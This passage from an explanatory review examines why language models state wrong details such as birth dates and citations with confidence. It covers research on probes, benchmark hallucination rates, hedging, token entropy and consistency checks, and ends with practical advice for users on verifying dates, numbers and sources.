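| Probe on the subject's hidden state | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
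| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Llama's answer probabilities did not help identify associated errors, which were about as likely as correct answers to receive the higher probability. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that a model's uncertainty indicates when its details are wrong.

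The best probe did a little better but was still unreliable. At one setting, it flagged 60% of Llama's associated errors but also 32% of its correct answers. At the same setting, it flagged 87% of unassociated errors and 7.5% of correct answers.

Training Llama to decline had a similar limit. When the researchers trained it to decline 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had got right, it declined 82% of new questions of the unassociated type. But it declined 28% of the associated type, about the same as the 29.5% it declined of those it had answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions of that type.

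### How far the result extends

This contrast comes partly from the threshold, which counts an error as associated only if it depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does. Other signals connected with that dependence are therefore likely to resemble those for correct answers too. A lower threshold would count more errors as associated, and the added ones would probably be easier to detect. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that their attention results partly follow from how they sorted the errors, and they treat the tests on hidden states as separate support. Scores for errors at every level of dependence would show whether the two types are distinct or are the ends of a continuous range.

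The blocking test also can't distinguish what a model has learned about a person from what it infers from their name. If a model is asked to name the father of an invented person called Ivan Petrov, it might suggest a Russian name. Blocking attention to "Ivan Petrov" would change that guess a great deal, even though the model has learned nothing about him.

If most associated errors were guesses of this kind, however, they should be about equally common for obscure and famous people. Cheang and colleagues found that these errors made up only 1% of Llama's answers about the least popular subjects, but 14% for the most popular. This suggests that most of these errors draw on something the model has learned about the person.

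The connection with partial knowledge is less certain, because the researchers didn't check whether the wrong answers were right at a coarser level. They left out questions about places to avoid arguments over the right level of detail, and they marked dates of birth only as right or wrong. We therefore don't know how many of the wrong dates had the right year, or whether those answers were mostly associated.

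The format of a date could affect how the test classifies an error in it. The test seems to measure the model's prediction at the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. Suppose a model knows someone's year of birth but not the month, and writes the month first. Blocking attention to the name would hardly change its guess at the month, so the test would classify the error as unassociated. If the model wrote the year first, with the same partial knowledge, the test could classify an error in the date as associated.

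*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) gives some independent support. It grouped questions by how often the entities in the question and the answer occur together. When they occurred together more often, models rated their answers as more certain and repeated them more consistently over ten attempts, even when the answers were wrong. The hallucination detection methods it tested also became steadily less accurate, and most were barely better than chance for the entities that occurred together most often.

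Results from Kim and colleagues are more favourable to internal signals. Among methods based on uncertainty, those that read a model's internal state were the best at detecting confident errors that persist however the question is rephrased. Methods that relied on the answer's wording were the worst, because a confident error contains no expression of doubt. The two findings are compatible, because an error can be persistent without being associated. A model might give the same common first name for the father of anyone it doesn't recognize. Methods that consulted outside sources corrected more of the persistent errors than uncertainty-based methods did.

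Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B are small models by current standards, and a larger one would probably make fewer errors about well-known people. But the errors that remain could be harder to detect. Llama got 95% of its answers wrong for the least popular subjects and 48% for the most popular, but the share of errors that were associated rose from about 1% to 29%.

A model's familiarity with a subject can therefore make its answers more accurate but also remove the warning when a detail is wrong. If a perfect detector removed every unassociated error from Llama's answers about the most popular subjects, 52 correct answers and 14 associated errors would remain out of every 100, so about one in five of the remaining answers would still be wrong.

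## Evidence from deployed models and their users: when to trust a detail

Chatbot users usually can't see the model's activations or token probabilities. They get one fluent answer and have to decide whether to believe details in it, such as a date. Tests of deployed models show how often such answers are wrong, how often models decline to answer, and how much the wording indicates that an answer may be wrong.

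### How AA-Omniscience counts errors

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of factual recall that the company Artificial Analysis runs on current models. It began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. An answer can be correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. If $C$, $I$, $P$ and $N$ are the numbers of each, the three main measures are

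$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{C}{C+I+P+N},\qquad \text{net score}=100\times\frac{C-I}{C+I+P+N},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{I}{I+P+N}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either gets wrong or declines. Suppose a model gets 90 out of 100 questions right, gets 8 wrong and declines 2. Only 8% of its responses are wrong, but its hallucination rate is 8 out of 10, or 80%.

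Results for current models show the same effect. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* covers a version launched in October 2026 without the questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a lower net score, 46. The other values in the table are calculated from the formulas, with rounding.

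| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

When Fable 5.1 lacks the answer, it gives a wrong one 69% of the time, compared with about 11% for Carbon. Across all questions, Fable 5.1 is wrong 22% of the time. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, because Fable 5.1 gives about nine more right answers per hundred questions than Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones.

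A low hallucination rate alone is weak evidence of how much a model knows. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* lists MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate on the previous version of the test, 1%. It presumably declined to answer almost every question it didn't know, which would be most of the test for a model that small. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero.

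### What these grades hide

None of these measures gives credit for partial knowledge. If the test asked for Mark Bils's date of birth, "22 March 1958" has the right year but would count as incorrect, just as a date in 1940 would. An answer of "1958" would presumably count as partial and earn no credit, like "I don't know".

Suppose a model gives a wrong full date for each of 100 birthdays. Its hallucination rate on them is 100%, even if every year is right. If the model gave only those correct years instead, the rate would fall to zero, although it would know no more than before. A change in the rate can therefore reflect a change in how models phrase their answers.

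The net score also encourages a model to name a day it is unsure of. Giving only the year earns nothing, so a model that is sure of the year should name the day whenever it is more than 50% sure of the day. Ellinger and Groh's scale gives credit for the year, which raises that threshold to 77%.

### Knowing more or knowing the limits

Models have improved quickly on this test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it, the leading models scored only slightly above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that gains in accuracy have come mainly from models knowing more facts, rather than getting better at telling what they know from what they don't. If they are right, further training will make wrong details rarer, but those that remain will be just as hard to spot.

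Fable 5.1 fits their argument. Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on an earlier version of the question set, at 57%. Fable 5.1 has a higher accuracy than that, but it still usually guesses when it lacks the answer.

On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini gave far fewer wrong answers than o4-mini, although the two had about the same knowledge. GPT-5-mini may simply have been more willing to decline, rather than better at recognizing which answers it would get wrong. When errors carried no penalty, it answered nearly everything. Compared with that, declining avoided roughly 73% of its errors but also lost roughly 27% of its correct answers. Treating its choice to answer or decline as a signal of whether its answer would be correct gives an AUROC of about 0.73, near the bottom of the range of 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona, Geva and Matias report for realistic questions.

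Gemini 4 Carbon is a better counterexample. If it had been made to answer the questions it declined and got one in ten right, the AUROC for its choice to answer or decline would be about 0.91. If it had got a third right, the AUROC would be about 0.83. The first figure is above the published range and the second is near its top, though Carbon answered a different set of questions. Artificial Analysis could measure the actual AUROC by rerunning the test with an instruction to answer every question.

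### Longer answers with citations

People often ask chatbots for explanations rather than single facts, then ask follow-up questions. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations like these, using 950 opening questions on law, medical guidelines, research papers and coding. A second model played the user and asked two follow-up questions, and every prompt told the model under test to cite sources for its factual claims.

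Outside coding, the researchers sampled up to five claims from each answer. A judging program searched for the cited source, read its full text where it could, and checked whether it existed as described and supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination, so a true claim with the wrong source counted too. For coding, the hallucination rate is the share of whole answers that contain an invented package or function, or a similar error.

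Averaged over the four fields, Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 60% without web search and 30% with it. For GPT-5.2 with thinking, the rates were 54% and 38%. But Opus did slightly worse with web search on coding, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it on legal questions.

The published rates for the research questions also include the share of claims citing a real source that didn't support them. The last column is the overall hallucination rate minus that share.

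| Model | Wrong source | Right source, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 28% | 47% |
| The same, with web search | 6% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 45% |
| The same, with web search | 7% | 23% |

With web search, GPT-5.2 corrected most of its wrong sources but made almost as many unsupported claims about real sources. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA, then wrote that its questions covered time-sensitive knowledge. According to the paper, the reference answers should not change over time.

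Fan and colleagues suggest that paper titles appear in many places online, while the details of a paper's content often appear only in its full text. A model would then learn the title better than the details, just as it may know a lot about a politician but not the politician's birthday. Models with web search also couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, so they would have missed many details. Some of the supposed errors may be the judge's mistakes, since its decisions about whether a source supported a claim matched those of human annotators on only 88% of about 120 claims.

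The researchers also asked short questions about little-known artworks and research papers, and about invented ones. Models were more likely to decline questions about invented items and to guess about real but obscure ones. The researchers suggest that real items leave some traces in the training text, which puts the model in a "dangerous middle zone" where a guess has some chance of being right. The account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which partial recognition of a name suppresses the refusal, would predict this pattern. But the experiment doesn't show that the models knew anything true about the obscure items, because it didn't score less specific answers.

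These models date from 2025, and newer ones probably have lower rates. Within both the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 families, the more capable models hallucinated less.

### The same question every day

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, looks at whether chatbots change their answers over time. The charity's staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

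Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main misinformation associated with any of the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated figures or policies as current, and chatbots were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases. Because it covers only 22 questions, the report is better evidence that these problems occur than of how common they are.

A chatbot's answer may change from one day to the next because the chatbot found a different web page or the company updated the model, so a change doesn't have to mean that the model has only partly learned the fact. Whatever the cause, someone who asked only on Sunday would have had no sign that Monday's answer would differ.

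Full Fact also found that several models gave a single answer to questions on which the rules differ among the four nations of the UK. A more general answer is worse here, because "this rule applies in the UK" is a broader claim than "this rule applies in England" and so is less likely to be true. Dropping a detail makes a statement safer only if the shorter statement follows from the longer one, as "born in 1958" follows from "born on 1 December 1958".

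### Whether hedges reveal a guess

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested whether models hedge more when they are wrong. They gave five open models 142 factual questions in two versions. One version was complete, such as "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" The other left out the subject, as in "Of which tribe was this chief?" A model that answers the second version has to guess who the chief is, so its wording should show more doubt.

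The models asked for clarification or declined on 34% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. Of those answers, 52% were wrong, compared with 39% for the complete questions. But only 27% of the wrong answers to incomplete questions contained a hedge, compared with 22% of those to complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance. The models mentioned the missing information or said whom they had assumed the question was about in only 6% of their answers to incomplete questions.

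Across both versions, 75% of wrong answers had no hedge. About 44% of all answers were wrong, compared with 64% of hedged answers and 40% of unhedged ones. A hedge is therefore a useful warning, but its absence is little reassurance. Classifying answers as right or wrong by their wording gave an AUROC of 0.56.

Sadi and colleagues' grading of wording probably lowers that figure. They counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but grouped "likely" with plain statements, so "likely 10 March 1879" would count as unhedged. They also told the models to answer concisely, which may have discouraged hedging. The rates may not apply to every language, since models admit ignorance at different rates in Arabic and English.

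A model might use hedges in its own way, so that its "perhaps" means something consistent even if a person would use the word differently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such a pattern in 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain, then sampled $K$ more answers to each question. The model's confidence in a sentence $s$ was

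$$\text{conf}(s)=1-\frac{\text{number of sampled answers that contradict } s}{K}$$

Averaging this over every sentence containing "I think" shows how confident the model typically is when it uses the phrase. These averages carried over fairly well to new questions from the same set but less well to other sets. For GPT-5, the typical error was 11 percentage points on the same set and 26 on a different one. A reader who learned what GPT-5's "I think" meant in one subject could be badly misled by it in another.

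The averages for different hedges were also close together. Within a set of questions, the standard deviation of these averages was between 8% and 29% of their mean, depending on the model. For GPT-5 it was 16%, so if the mean confidence across its hedges were 80%, the average for each hedge would typically differ from that by about 13 points.

Models seemed to rank hedges consistently, but much of this consistency came from sentences without any hedge, which Liu and Cohan included as a separate category. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings on different sets was 0.88 with that category and 0.27 without it. For one smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, leaving it out made almost no difference. In most models, then, whether a sentence has a hedge matters more than which hedge it has. The study compares wording with agreement among samples rather than with the truth, so even a model with perfectly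 consistent hedges could state an error without a hedge if it repeated that error across samples.

### Which part of a date is doubtful

Even an accurate hedge can fail to say where the doubt lies. In Ellinger and Groh's example, "Probably March 10, 1879", the word "probably" applies to the whole date. Suppose it means that the model gives the date a 60% chance of being right. The model could be in any of three states:

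| Chance the year is right | Chance the month is right, given the year | Chance the day is right, given both | Chance the full date is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| 84% | 84% | 84% | about 60% |

In the first case, a reader can rely on "March 1879" and needs to check only the day. In the second, the year itself needs checking. The sentence is the same in all three cases, whereas "Born in 1879, probably on 10 March" would distinguish the first case from the others. To write that, the model would have to track its uncertainty about each part of the date and express it accurately. The results on hedging suggest that current models would often have trouble expressing it accurately.

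### When low entropy gives no warning

A provider could measure a model's uncertainty directly instead of inferring it from the model's wording. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) used token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities across possible next tokens as it writes. This can be computed from one answer, unlike entropy measured across repeated samples. They asked four open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, 100 questions with known answers and 100 with none, such as questions about invented diseases and people.

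Token entropy separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 0.76. The models' stated confidence did worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.28 to 0.36, because it tended to be higher when they were making something up. Many of the questions were designed to elicit made-up answers, which may explain why stated confidence did worse here than in Xia and colleagues' test, where it was near chance.

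A provider can use entropy to decide which answers to check. Without checks, 75.8% of the answers were acceptable. When a checker examined the 30% of answers with the highest entropy and replaced any fabrications with a refusal, this rose to 90.2%. Checking the longest 30% instead gave 87.6%, and checking a random 30% would have given about 83%.

For citations, however, the signal reversed, and the models wrote invented citations with lower entropy than real ones. Mason and Anand suggest that a model can easily produce a name and year in the usual format, but is less certain when recalling the details of a real publication. A detector that flags high entropy would then flag more real citations than false ones. The size of this effect is uncertain because citations were only a small part of the test. Looking up whether the cited source existed raised the score from 90.2% to 91.8%.

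A model trained to say "I don't know" may do so with very low entropy, so by this measure the refusal looks the same as a fact the model is sure of. A user who can read the refusal isn't misled, but a provider can't treat low entropy as a sign that the model knows the answer. Average entropy also becomes harder to compare between models that refuse often and models that rarely do.

Mason and Anand also offer a proof that no model can always be honest if it sees only the question. In their example, a user asks what a Dr. Yamamoto concluded in a 2021 study. If the study exists, the model should report the conclusion, and if not, it should decline. But the question is the same in both cases, so the model's probabilities for the two responses are also the same, and they can't both be above one half.

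The proof assumes a fixed model, but a real model learns from text that may depend on whether the study exists. The proof therefore applies most directly to details that had no effect on the training text, such as a birthday that was never published.

### How readers respond to fluent errors

Readers don't make up for these missing warnings. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports on a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, which found that people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when its information was badly wrong. Tools for checking the answers seemed to make people more sceptical.

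A warning can help too. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), 419 people rated the accuracy of genuine text and of text with minor or major hallucinations. Those who first read a warning about hallucinations rated both kinds of false text as less accurate, while their ratings of genuine text didn't change significantly. But lower ratings don't show that readers could identify the wrong detail, and a warning on every answer might lose its effect.

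Someone who knows the subject well can sometimes spot an error that other readers would miss. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarize a paper that Illingworth had co-written about poetry workshops on environmental change. Claude dated the paper to 2019 and said it had proved that poetry improves memory by 27%. The paper came out in 2018, was not about memory and contained no such figure. Illingworth points out that a precise number makes a sentence look as if someone has checked it.

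### Judge the detail separately from the subject

The first practical rule is not to trust a detail just because the general account around it is correct. For three of the four models Ellinger and Groh tested, more than half of the wrong dates had the right year. The HalluHard results show the same pattern in citations, which often paired a real source with an unsupported claim. So when an answer correctly describes Bils as a macroeconomist, that is only weak evidence that the birthday it gives is right.

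A reader can apply this rule by splitting a sentence into claims and asking how often texts about the subject state each one. Biographies of an economist nearly always give the person's field and often the university, but may never give a birthday. This is only a rough guide, because people seldom know what text a model was trained on. General claims can also be wrong. In Huang and colleagues' study, most unsupported claims were still unsupported when made less specific.

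### Ask again in a fresh conversation

A second rule is to ask the question several times and keep only what the answers share. ChatGPT gave three different dates for Bils's birth, all in 1958, so this rule would keep only the year, which is correct. This is a manual version of DRAG, the method Yona and colleagues proposed.

Each attempt should start a new conversation, because earlier answers in the same conversation remain in the model's input and it may repeat them. In HalluHard, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from a model's first answer reappeared in later answers. A chatbot that remembers past conversations may repeat its answers even in a new one. The question should also not contain the earlier answer, as in "Was it 22 March?", because a model may accept a wrong detail that it wouldn't produce on its own, as Davidson and colleagues' experiments showed.

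A detail that the answers share may still be wrong. All 20 of Gemma's answers, for example, put Harold Urey's birth in 1898, five years too late. If the chatbot searches the web, several answers may also rely on the same page, in which case their agreement shows only that the search found that page more than once.

### What five matching answers are worth

Disagreement among answers is a good reason to doubt a detail, but agreement is much weaker evidence that it is right. How much weaker depends on how often the model repeats the same error. In an invented example, someone asks a chatbot for the birthdays of 100 people, five times each in separate conversations. The first answer is right for 60 people and wrong for 40. When the first answer is right, the other four all match it 90% of the time. For 10 of the 40 wrong answers, the other four also all match the first 90% of the time. For the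 remaining 30, the five answers never all match.

| First answer | People | All five agree | Some disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Wrong, fixed error | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Wrong, error varies | 30 | 0 | 30 |

All five answers agree for 63 people, and 54 of those birthdays (86%) are right, compared with 60% of first answers overall. When the answers disagree, the first one is right for only 6 of 37 people (16%).

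In general, let $c$ be the share of first answers that are right, $a$ the chance that a right answer appears all five times, and $b$ the same chance for a wrong one. Then

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{all agree})=\frac{ca}{ca+(1-c)b}$$

Here $c$ is 0.6, $a$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 0.225, a quarter of 0.9. Assuming that errors never repeat would set $b$ to zero and make five matching answers certain to be right. If half of the errors were fixed, the probability that they were right would be 75%. Asking five more times would help little, because the model would usually repeat its fixed errors.

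Agreement is weaker evidence for obscure people, because more of the first answers are wrong. If the first answer were right for only 20 people out of 100, and a quarter of the errors were still fixed, then 18 right answers and 18 wrong ones would agree all five times. Five matching answers would be right only half the time. But models may have fewer fixed errors about people they know little about. Associated hallucinations, which draw on a strong learned link with the subject, were much more common for popular subjects in Cheang and colleagues' test.

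The rate of fixed errors, where a model gives the same wrong answer every time, isn't well known. In Kim and colleagues' tests, 36% of errors persisted without any expression of doubt. The share of fixed errors was probably lower, because a model can be wrong every time but give a different answer each time. Inviting the models to say "I don't know" cut the 36% to 4%.

It is therefore worth adding such an invitation and counting any admission of ignorance as disagreement. If only 4% of the errors in the first example stayed the same on every attempt, five matching answers would be right 97% of the time. That is optimistic for five attempts, because Kim and colleagues used more variations and needed only one admission among them.

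### Look up dates, numbers, names and citations

Checking an important detail against an independent source is better than asking the model about it again, however many times. Dates, numbers, names and citations most need checking, because they are hard to infer from the rest of an answer and errors in them don't make the text read any worse. They are also usually quick to check. Illingworth asks for the original source of a claim every time and says it takes about two minutes.

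Citations need checking even when they look complete. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a February 2025 test of five popular chatbots, using health questions designed to push them towards mistakes. When the researchers asked for ten scientific references, the median completeness score was 40%, according to AIhub's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026). None of 25 attempts produced a fully accurate list. These chatbots are now old, and the HalluHard results suggest that web search removes most references to the wrong source.

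A reader checking a citation has to find the passage that states the detail, not just confirm that the paper exists. Without that check, a link to a real page can make a wrong date more convincing. Even with web search, 46% of GPT-5.2's claims on research questions cited a real source that didn't support them.

Looking things up has limits too. A website may have copied its date from a chatbot or from another site with the same mistake, so two pages that agree may not be independent. Some details, such as the birthday of a private person, may not be published anywhere reliable. If a source supports only the year, the reader can keep the year and leave out the day.
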